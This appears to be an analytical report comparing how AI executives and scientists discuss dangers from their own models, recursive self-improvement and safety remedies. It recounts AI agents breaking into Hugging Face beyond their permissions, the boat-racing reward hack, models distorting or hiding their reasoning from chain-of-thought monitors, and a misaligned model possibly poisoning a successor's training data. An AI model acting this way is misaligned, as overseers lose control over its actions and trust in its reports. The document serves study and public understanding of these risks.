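Amodei's statement about the Hugging Face attack applies to "every frontier AI company", which would include the leading Chinese ones. But he proposes approaching China through governments, so he gave the founders of Chinese companies no particular reason to respond. Rugaber and colleagues report that in late September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, although Trump said he did not want to cooperate too much.

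Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public, and the company reportedly needs Beijing's approval to talk to the media. He may see no danger in DeepSeek's models, or he may see one and not be allowed to mention it. Z.ai's leaders do discuss extreme risks, but the Future of Life Institute's finding is about risk in general, so it does not show whether they include Z.ai's own models among those risks.

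### The companies compared

| Company and leader | Best evidence that the leader counts the company's own models | Best evidence against | Does the leader pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Amodei | January 2026: uses Claude's misbehavior in tests as examples. September 2026: acknowledges Anthropic's break-ins | September 2026: builds his forecast on OpenAI's agents and calls Anthropic's incidents less severe | Yes |
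| OpenAI: Altman | October 2026: promises to disclose more cases of OpenAI's models acting without permission | October 2026: people who want AI must accept "some bad things" | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: Hassabis | September 2026: endorses Amodei's essay | September 2026: does not mention Gemini, days before Google confirmed its break-ins | Only by implication |
| xAI: Musk | Summer 2026: wants competitors to test one another's models | September 2026: "Dario is right", with no mention of Grok | Only by implication |
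| Microsoft: Nadella | September 2026: AI "we build" must stay under human control | September 2026: "we" may mean everyone | Unclear |
| Microsoft: Suleyman | September 2026: controlling superhuman AI is an immense challenge | September 2026: his main example is Claude | No, he points to a rival's model |
| Meta: Zuckerberg | September 2026: every laboratory must train its models safely | September 2026: people will not want misaligned agents, so the incentives are already there | No |
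| Nvidia: Huang | 2023: no AI should learn without a human in the loop | September 2026: "run as fast as you can" | The test barely applies |
| DeepSeek: Liang | Rarely speaks in public | Rarely speaks in public | Impossible to judge |

Amodei and Altman are the only two leaders who clearly treat their own models as a possible danger. Both of their companies had disclosed serious incidents. Meta had also confirmed a break-in before Zuckerberg gave his reply, but he did not mention it. An incident seems to make it easier for a leader to speak about his own models, but it does not seem to force him to.

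Both companies were also planning to sell shares to the public. The investor Michael Burry called the united front "self-serving" and argued that warnings of danger work as hype before a stock market launch and could disguise slowing growth. The timing deserves suspicion, but postponing a product is an expensive form of hype, and Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay did not leave it short of willing investors. Burry also argued that language models are not AGI, so there is nothing meaningful to slow down. This is beside the point, because the agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they count as AGI.

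The comparison is uneven in other ways. Amodei wrote a long essay, while Musk's first reply was three words. A person who writes at length has more chances to mention his own company and to qualify what he says about it. The table includes Huang because he is prominent in the debate, but Nvidia mainly sells chips, so whether it passes this test may reveal little about how anyone trains a frontier model.

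How openly a leader discusses the dangers of his own models does not show how carefully his company handles them. On the day Altman told CNBC that OpenAI sometimes chose not to train a model, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the break-ins. His statements that autumn may reflect a real change at OpenAI, but only evidence from inside the company could show that its executives now listen when an employee raises a similar concern.

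## How chief scientists and technical founders differ from chief executives

OpenAI's chief scientist has spoken more bluntly about misaligned AI than its chief executive, as one might expect, since chief executives have investors and governments to keep happy. In September 2026 the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained in detail why the company's methods might not keep its models under control, a few days after Sam Altman, the chief executive, told an interviewer that things had gone "quite well so far". At Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the difference is small or runs the other way.

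Which group is blunter also depends on the subject. Chief executives have said the most alarming things about how badly AI could turn out. Altman talked about "lights out for all of us", and Shontell puts Elon Musk's estimate of the chance of doom at 10 to 20%, slightly below Dario Amodei's. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki is blunt about how little his field knows, but he gives no such estimate and never mentions extinction.

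### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki argues that AI is grown more than designed. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a trained model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they don't understand its behavior as a whole. He concludes that nobody can assume such a system follows human principles or applies them to new cases as a person would.

In the long run, Pachocki cares more about value alignment (holding to good principles) than about goal alignment (trying to do the task). A model learns its values in some situations and has to apply them in others, which resemble its training less as it becomes more capable. He wants future models to keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is watching.

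He describes two ways of training for this and finds a weakness in each. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, usually as judged by another AI. This works well on average, but the results depend on which situations the training covered. His example is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits. They seem to have learned a particular prohibition without the principle behind it.

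Developers can also build on what a model learned from its original training text, for instance by steering it toward a well-behaved character. Pachocki thinks heavy optimization can undo this, because a model trained hard enough on very difficult goals can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent incidents with another company's model, which he doesn't name. Three days later, Anthropic reported much the same fault in Claude.

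Since no theory predicts how training will carry over to new situations, Pachocki thinks the ability to check a model may matter even more than the methods for aligning it. OpenAI's main check is to read the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes as it works through a problem. The company tries not to reward or punish the notes themselves, so that training doesn't teach the model to fake them and they still show how it reached its answer. OpenAI hid the notes from users of its first reasoning model mainly so that nobody would have a reason to make them look nicer.

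According to Pachocki, this check is getting less dependable for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He hopes to fix some of these problems, partly with monitors that examine a model's internal activity, but he expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

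OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the same decline, so Pachocki was not contradicting the company. He also defended the product, writing that Astra was "significantly better aligned" than the previous model, a judgment that rests partly on the monitoring he worries about. He is much less frank about OpenAI's management than about its technology. He does not mention the German wiki episode, which the company had confirmed the day before, or the warning signs its staff had missed in May.

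### What Altman said in the same weeks

In late July, days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people. He expected the result to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A month later he told the podcaster David Senra that AI might one day escape human control, but he also feared that people preoccupied with this risk would give up a lot of liberty for safety (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*).

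Altman's interview with Axios on 2 September is the closest match to Pachocki's essay, which appeared four days later. Altman said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that caution was extremely warranted, but that he did not want to "go too doomer". Allen reports that he preferred to base the case for caution on the speed of progress and on models becoming superhuman in many of their abilities, rather than on the Hugging Face incident. Pachocki used that incident as evidence that OpenAI's training had failed to produce the behavior it wanted. A listener could take Altman's argument as praise for the models, which is hard to do with Pachocki's.

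The day after the essay, Axios published another interview with Altman, in which he said this was the best time in the world to start a company. He said that with Astra, anyone who wanted a company had "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* points out that his two interviews don't contradict each other and that OpenAI needs people to believe both.

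Altman's public statements then moved closer to those of his chief scientist. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), in an interview on 11 September he called the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He also said that the company should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it and that it would follow human intent. In October he discussed GPT-6.1 Astra as specifically as Pachocki did in writing, telling Politico that OpenAI had held the model back because it failed an internal alignment evaluation, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview.

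Altman still tends to mention loss of control alongside another danger, that a few people will gain too much power in the name of safety. Pachocki also worries about concentrated power, but he doesn't blame safety measures for it. His concern is that a few people with a large computer could soon do the work of thousands of experts.

### Clark, Kaplan and Amodei at Anthropic

At a conference in Berkeley in October 2025, Jack Clark gave one of the most fearful speeches by a founder of a leading AI company. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds that they are real creatures. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) describes AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", whereas Altman told the Senate in 2023 that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature".

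Clark said he was "deeply afraid", and explained why with an experiment he and Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. An AI agent was rewarded for its score in a boat racing game. It found a spot where it could hit the same high-scoring barrel repeatedly instead of finishing the race, crashing into walls and catching fire on every lap. Amodei said he loved the boat because "it explains the safety problem". Clark sees no difference between the boat and a language model that pursues a reward for seeming helpful.

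The boat is a clear example of misaligned AI, but it was trained on only one game. A language model learns from a wide range of human writing and may not focus on maximizing a single score in the same way. Amodei now doubts arguments that depend on an AI pursuing one narrow goal above all else.

Clark also said that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a product Anthropic had just released, showed far more signs of being aware of its own situation than earlier models had, and that it sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He added that his argument did not depend on whether the model was truly self-aware, because nobody could fully explain or predict the behavior either way.

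But Clark is a former technology journalist, not a scientist, and *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) describes him as Anthropic's head of policy. Some of the starkest language from OpenAI also came from someone in a similar role. In early September 2026, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published a memo about "sovereign agents". Ball expects that such agents will run in so many places that no human can shut them down, and that they may do things people will one day consider crimes.

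Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has been more measured, at least in front of politicians. In December 2023 he took part in a Senate forum with "guarding against doomsday scenarios" in its title. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) first said that Anthropic wanted to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems", and that AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Two months earlier Amodei, his chief executive, had publicly estimated the odds of a civilization-scale catastrophe. Kaplan has since given much starker warnings about AI that builds its own successors.

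Amodei is the main counterexample to the idea that chief executives speak less openly. His long 2026 essays discuss the same topics as Pachocki's and go further in describing what could happen. He is also a researcher, as the boat story shows, so he belongs to both groups.

### Legg, Hassabis and Pichai at Google

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief scientist until 2023, has thought about the dangers of AGI for more than two decades. He told TIME that he used to bring up the subject to see how people would react, and that many found it "completely bonkers".

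In September 2026 Legg told the *Financial Times* that AI's capabilities must not get ahead of safety. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, he said Amodei's proposal to slow down was worth considering but that people needed to work out how to do it. Demis Hassabis had given nearly the same answer. Both men also signed the DeepMind Institute's opening essay, so they sometimes use the same words on this subject.

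Legg is not especially blunt about outcomes in his more technical work either. He co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety, which described a misaligned AI as an adversary. Fortune (2025) noted that the paper did not specify how AGI might lead to human extinction and mostly covered ways to prevent severe harm.

These two often discuss extreme risks in interviews. The gap is wider between them and Sundar Pichai, who runs Google as a whole and rarely discusses such risks in interviews. Pichai answers to Google's shareholders, which Hassabis seldom had to do when he ran a laboratory inside the company.

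People who work on alignment every day are not always the most worried. In an interview with the podcaster Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, described catastrophic misalignment as plausible but unlikely. He thought a bigger difficulty was getting safety work done inside a company with competing priorities. Even so, he and his colleague Anca Dragan wrote in September 2026 that the reasoning of Astra, a competitor's model, was becoming worryingly less readable. Pachocki has made the same complaint about Astra.

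### Sutskever, Leike and LeCun

Ilya Sutskever, Pachocki's predecessor as OpenAI's chief scientist, told TIME while he held the post that human babies prove a weaker being can have stronger ones act in its interests. "Parents care very deeply about the well-being of their children," he said, and asked how this imprinting works. The comparison sounds hopeful, but Sutskever was also admitting that he did not yet know what would make AI care about people as evolution made parents care about their children.

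When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote a warm farewell message. He said he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and he praised Pachocki's leadership of its research. There is little in the message to suggest that his job had been keeping him from speaking more bluntly. He then co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build only a safe superintelligent AI, and became its chief executive in 2025. Because he still had investors after leaving OpenAI, his case is weak evidence of how scientists talk when they have none.

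Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI with Sutskever, resigned the same week Sutskever left. The two had seen much of the same evidence, but only Leike criticized the company. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Confino, 2024). Altman replied that he was "super appreciative" of Leike's contributions to OpenAI's safety culture.

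Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, bluntly rejects the fear that AI will threaten humanity, which he called ridiculous in 2023. He has long argued that the desire to dominate comes from human evolution, not intelligence, so engineers can build intelligent machines without it. Mark Zuckerberg was slightly more cautious in April 2024, when he said only that existential risks would not arise within a year. LeCun's argument is a fair reply to stories about machines that crave power, but it doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were mostly trying to improve a test score and caused harm without any desire to dominate.

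### The pairs side by side

| Company | Scientist or founder | Chief executive | Who warns more bluntly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Pachocki: present training and monitoring may fail | Altman: caution, but "quite well so far" | Pachocki |
| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | Clark: "deeply afraid" | Amodei: long essays on what could go wrong | About equal |
| Anthropic, late 2023 | Kaplan: measured | Amodei: a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe | Amodei |
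| Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Legg: safety must keep up | Hassabis, until August: the direction is correct | About equal |
| Google, since 2023 | Legg: often raises the risks of AGI | Pichai: rarely mentions extreme risks | Legg |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | LeCun: the fear is ridiculous | Zuckerberg: not within a year | Zuckerberg, barely |

The pairs are enough to reject a general rule, because LeCun and Amodei are exceptions to it. They can't show how large the average difference is, because there are only six pairs and the people in them are famous partly for what they have said about this subject.

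Altman and Pichai, the chief executives in the pairs that support the claim, did not make their names in AI research, whereas Amodei and Hassabis did. A leader's background may therefore matter more than his job title, but the two are hard to separate with so few leaders to compare.

In most pairs, the two leaders also made different kinds of statements. Pachocki explained himself in an essay, while Altman was answering questions between appointments. Amodei's essay of 12 September is a fairer comparison with Pachocki's, since both men wrote at length in the same week about the same break-in. The chief executive's essay is at least as alarming as the scientist's.

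### Why they might differ

Scientists' closeness to the evidence is probably a better explanation for how they talk than for how worried they are. Pachocki can describe two training methods and how they fail because he oversees that work, while Altman hears about the results and repeats the conclusions. But LeCun and Shah also know the research well, and neither expects a catastrophe.

Duties to investors and governments seem to explain more of Altman's caution. He gave the Axios interview just before he addressed technology ministers from the G20 countries, on a visit that included a public conversation with the US commerce secretary. OpenAI was also planning to sell shares, though he told Shontell that he would have no trouble standing up to investors if he had to stop development. Clark's speech shows that bluntness can provoke a government. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser,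 accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favorable regulation, and Amodei, as chief executive, had to deal with the reaction. A week later he published a statement that stressed how much the company agreed with the administration.

The audience also matters. Clark was speaking to people who already took the danger seriously, and he said they might be the only ones who expected AI to go as far as he did. Kaplan was writing for senators. According to the World Economic Forum, Amodei said on stage with Hassabis at Davos in January 2026 that people could address the risk if they all worked together. He published his far darker essay the same month. But Clark also shared his fears with the public, publishing the speech in his newsletter and arguing that companies should tell many more people what worried them.

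A more suspicious explanation is that the company benefits from having its chief scientist reassure people who worry about safety while its chief executive deals with customers and ministers. The Next Web describes OpenAI as saying the same thing "through two mouths", and argues that a company that warns about its own products is harder to legislate against.

Some of the evidence fits. OpenAI published Pachocki's essay on its own website. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the same day the company published an unsigned post about how fast its agents were speeding up its research. Altman and Pachocki had also written a joint note about the company's goals that emphasized tools that benefit everyone, according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*.

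At OpenAI, however, the public roles of scientists and managers overlap. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and its former chief technology officer, was the public face of the Astra launch and welcomed everyone to "the AGI era". The same week, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), he also had to discuss whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before the Hugging Face attack.

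None of this shows that anyone planned the contrast, and a company can benefit from an honest warning. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the laboratories "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. Pachocki's message also had a drawback for OpenAI, because it gave customers and regulators a standard to hold the company to. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if it needed to. Three weeks later, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. That is a smaller step than holding back the training of a larger model, but a company interested only in appearances would probably have avoided it.

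## What executives say about AI that builds its own successors

Pachocki and Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, partly because AI had begun to take part in that development. They call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, because each advance helps produce the next. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

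### How the loop works

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write code to try it, run experiments, work out whether the change helped, and add what worked to the next large training run. OpenAI notes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems at Google DeepMind now help researchers design new models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. If this help produces a more capable model, that model can take over more of the work, and its successor may arrive sooner.

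Executives connect AI that builds its own successors with loss of control mainly because checking a model takes time. Suppose a company needs four months to study a new model properly and trains one every six months. If AI cuts the interval to two months, the company has to either delay the next model or let a model it doesn't yet understand help build it. Amodei had this kind of problem in mind when he wrote that self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, also covers automated research in its chapter on loss of control.

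Another worry is that a model could pass its flaws on. Suppose developers use a model to grade training examples for its successor, and it slightly favors work that looks finished over work that is finished. The successor may learn the same preference and then grade examples for a third model. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the fault becomes harder to trace to its source with each generation. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also considered the possibility that a misaligned model would deliberately poison a later model's training data. Executives talk about the risk of passing on flaws much less than about speed, and Pachocki's essay doesn't mention it.

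### Code, speed and independence

People who say that AI is building AI may be making very different claims. They may mean that AI writes most of a company's code, that it speeds up the company's research, or that it builds its successor without human help.

The claim about code has the most evidence. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, according to Salvaggio. Across Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Within Google DeepMind, AI had done most of the work on 91.3% of code changes by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site.

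But a company that automates most of its coding may not do research much faster. The commentary explains why with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that says the steps nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time not sped up + share sped up ÷ how much faster it gets)

If coding takes 40% of the time in a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.04)). Even instant coding would only raise that to about 1.7. Google's figures fit this pattern. AI did most of the work on nine in ten of DeepMind's code changes, yet the Argon report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

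AI can speed up research a lot while people still choose every experiment. For safety, that speed may matter more than whether AI works alone. METR criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before it could do all the work itself.

### OpenAI's automated intern

In June 2025, Altman wrote that scientists were telling OpenAI they were two or three times as productive as before AI. According to Fortune (2025), he called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code without human involvement. That October, he set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

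On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defined an "intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and announced the outcome itself.

OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor, the figure that attracted the most attention. OpenAI was counting the time agents spent running, in eight-hour units, though Kahn described the figure as more than three days of research output. A single agent running day and night would log three workdays every 24 hours, whether or not it found anything useful. The figure shows that OpenAI gives its agents a lot of work, but it doesn't show that they do the work of three researchers.

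The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents stayed near $150 until late July, then passed $600 by mid-August. Willison noticed the jump and guessed that it happened when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, one new model roughly quadrupled the use of AI in OpenAI's research within weeks.

OpenAI was fairly careful in interpreting these numbers. It reported that its researchers were running more experiments than ever but also had much more computing power. Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text agents produced, but this is weak evidence that people still did the planning, since a decision can take one sentence and the resulting code thousands of lines. The company did not estimate how much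 faster its research had become overall. It wrote only that the findings fitted many employees' impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" progress.

OpenAI's target for 2028 is an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision", which is less extreme than AI that builds its successor without people. The company wrote that it does not yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement.

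In an essay published the same day, Pachocki cites internal results for his "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, but he doesn't say what those results are. He thinks the main challenge is to get there in a way that "leaves the future in humanity's hands". He wants companies to do this by strengthening alignment and monitoring as AI improves, and by coordinating to slow down when they need time to build confidence in those safeguards.

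### Anthropic's estimate of its own speed

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that people would have to decide, probably between 2027 and 2030, whether to let AI systems train their own successors. He thought the result could be very good, or could be the point where people lost control.

A month later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic might be only one to two years from having one generation of AI build the next by itself. In September he wrote that recursive self-improvement had started across the industry, including at Anthropic. He was referring to AI that makes human researchers faster, whereas the decision Kaplan described was about AI that trains its successors with little human involvement. But a company that keeps giving AI more of the work may find it hard to say when it moved from one to the other.

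In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality.

The best outside evidence about speed also concerns Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace would have risen by only about 20% without that help, instead of doubling.

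Those numbers are very uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be poor guides to messier work. Readers also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

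The visit also showed that Anthropic had sounded surer in public than in private. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the gain in research speed as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

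The rounding dispute affects how one judges Anthropic's warning system. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public could have learned in August that Anthropic was close to that threshold. Instead, Amodei told the public in September that AI was advancing "drastically faster", and the numbers came out in November.

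### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google published its finding of no significant acceleration, along with a second finding that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved. According to 虎嗅网, only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, while the other 88.1% needed people to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite important parts. Google counted a request as autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so a stricter definition would have put the share that needed people above 88.1%.

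In an interview published by the *Financial Times* on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over Google DeepMind in August, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. He also credited recursive self-improvement with strengthening DeepMind's position against its competitors, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability Advancements* (Faridi, 2026).

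The two accounts can be partly reconciled. The October figures run only to September, and Argon was the first of the four models to come out. Kavukcuoglu also didn't claim that the loop runs by itself, and AI might greatly speed up particular steps without speeding up the whole process much. But he was explaining all the Gemini 4 releases, including Argon. Decrypt reported in October that Google had attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment. For Argon at least, the explanation in Google's safety report differs from the one Kavukcuoglu emphasized in a newspaper.

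The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because Google published figures with it and Kavukcuoglu's reported remarks include none. Google also had reason to find little acceleration in a document about losing control, and to find a lot when explaining to a financial newspaper why it had caught up.

According to 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, Kavukcuoglu promised that Google would never completely give up human oversight, to keep AI far more capable than people from escaping control.

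| Company | Does AI write most of the code? | Does AI speed up research? | Does AI build its successor without people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its September report gives no share | Yes, but it gives no overall figure | No; it aims for a supervised AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Anthropic | Yes, 80% in May 2026 | Yes, about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, by METR's estimate | No; Amodei thought in January 2026 that it might be one to two years away |
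| Google DeepMind | Yes, 91.3% of code changes | Not significantly, by its October report; a major factor, by Kavukcuoglu in November | No; people still had a large part in 88% of code changes |

### Reasons to doubt a runaway loop

Some experts think this is less dramatic than executives make it sound. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It describes some observers who expect fully automated research to weaken people's ability to understand and control AI, and others who see the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

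The sceptics can point to physical limits, since a large training run takes months and a company that needs more computing power has to wait for chips and buildings. 虎嗅网 also cites work by the economist Charles Jones on how much harder discoveries become after people have made the easy ones. If problems get harder faster than models get better, self-improvement levels off. A METR note from August 2026, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, found no clear speed-up in public records of algorithmic improvement, including two contests to train small models quickly. METR was somewhat puzzled by this, because the discovery of software flaws and mathematical results had clearly accelerated.

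However, METR's later, much closer look at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* as thezvi, says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. It is naive because it assumes that the trend will hold and that the remaining human tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. The physical limits are probably a better reason to expect the loop to slow eventually than to expect it to slow in 2027. They also offer limited reassurance about control, because even a laboratory that only doubles its speed has half as long to check each model.

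### A danger that companies pursue

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each called self-improving AI a danger while using it to build their models. OpenAI announced that it had reached its research-intern goal on the same day its chief scientist called for "extreme caution". Salvaggio treats the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom, and notes that METR's findings appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors can take evidence that AI is accelerating dangerously as a sign that a company is ahead of its competitors.

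The companies' first defense of building such AI is that their rivals will do it anyway. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses on self-improvement because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He adds that he does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively, especially in the short term. These views are consistent, since someone can want everybody to slow down but refuse to do so alone. In his latest response to the problem, Amodei proposed on 30 November that Congress bar companies from using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop its successor for 60 to 90 days, according to 虎嗅网.

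But each company is also a rival that the others cite, so when OpenAI says it has to automate research to keep up, it gives Google and Anthropic another reason to do the same. The argument also assumes that the world is safer with OpenAI at the frontier. Pachocki thinks a company has to be at the frontier to influence how AI turns out, but it can only use that influence to slow development if it is willing to risk losing its position. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the laboratories could choose to stop.

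The second defense is that automated research could make AI safer. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Pachocki thinks that without help from more powerful AI, people are unlikely to work out soon how training carries over to new situations. He also points out that past safety advances were closely tied to general progress. For instance, developers could not monitor models' written reasoning until they had models that reasoned in writing.

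This is the better of the two arguments, but Pachocki himself raises a strong objection. He writes that current methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. It is much easier to measure whether a model writes faster code than whether it will keep good values in an unfamiliar situation. Automated research may therefore improve capabilities sooner than alignment. An automated alignment researcher also has to be trustworthy before anyone can rely on its results, and making AI trustworthy is the problem it was supposed to solve. People could still check some of its work, but they would have less time.

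*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety research, and whether human oversight can keep up. OpenAI's progress report gives detailed figures on spending, running time and experiments, but none on how much of its agents' work went into safety. Such a figure would be the most direct test of the second defense, and OpenAI is in a good position to publish it.

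OpenAI concedes that the possible benefits of rapid self-improvement don't necessarily mean it should pursue it, and it has slowed some of the work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, and over the following week Astra-class models used 59.2% less computing power in the training work OpenAI examined. But its researchers used 17.2% more for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that plans for pacing AI must also cover what companies do with the computing power they free up.

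## The remedies executives propose

A remedy can sound strict and still change little about what a company does, as OpenAI's restrictions on Astra showed. Most of the remedies executives propose would not bind their own company if its model were the problem, at least until a government makes them compulsory.

### Making the models safer

Anthropic trains Claude on a written statement of values that it calls a constitution. Claude learns to judge and revise its answers by the constitution's principles, and Anthropic hopes it will then apply them in situations nobody foresaw. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei thought it was feasible to train Claude that year to almost never go against the constitution's spirit. The earliest of Claude's four known break-ins happened the same month. Pachocki doubts such training because he thinks its results depend on which situations it covered, and that dependence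 may well explain the break-in. Because the constitution is public, outsiders can compare Claude's conduct with it, but Anthropic alone decides whether a model that falls short is good enough to use.

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings, for instance by finding a pattern of activity that appears when the model deceives someone. If they succeed, a company could check a model's aims without relying on what the model writes. Amodei has promoted this work for years, but he wrote in his September essay that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, as Olson points out. A company that found something alarming would still have to act on it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

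OpenAI and Anthropic also use AI to monitor AI, because people can't read everything that thousands of agents write. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* gives some evidence of how well this works. Anthropic ran an automated reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website.

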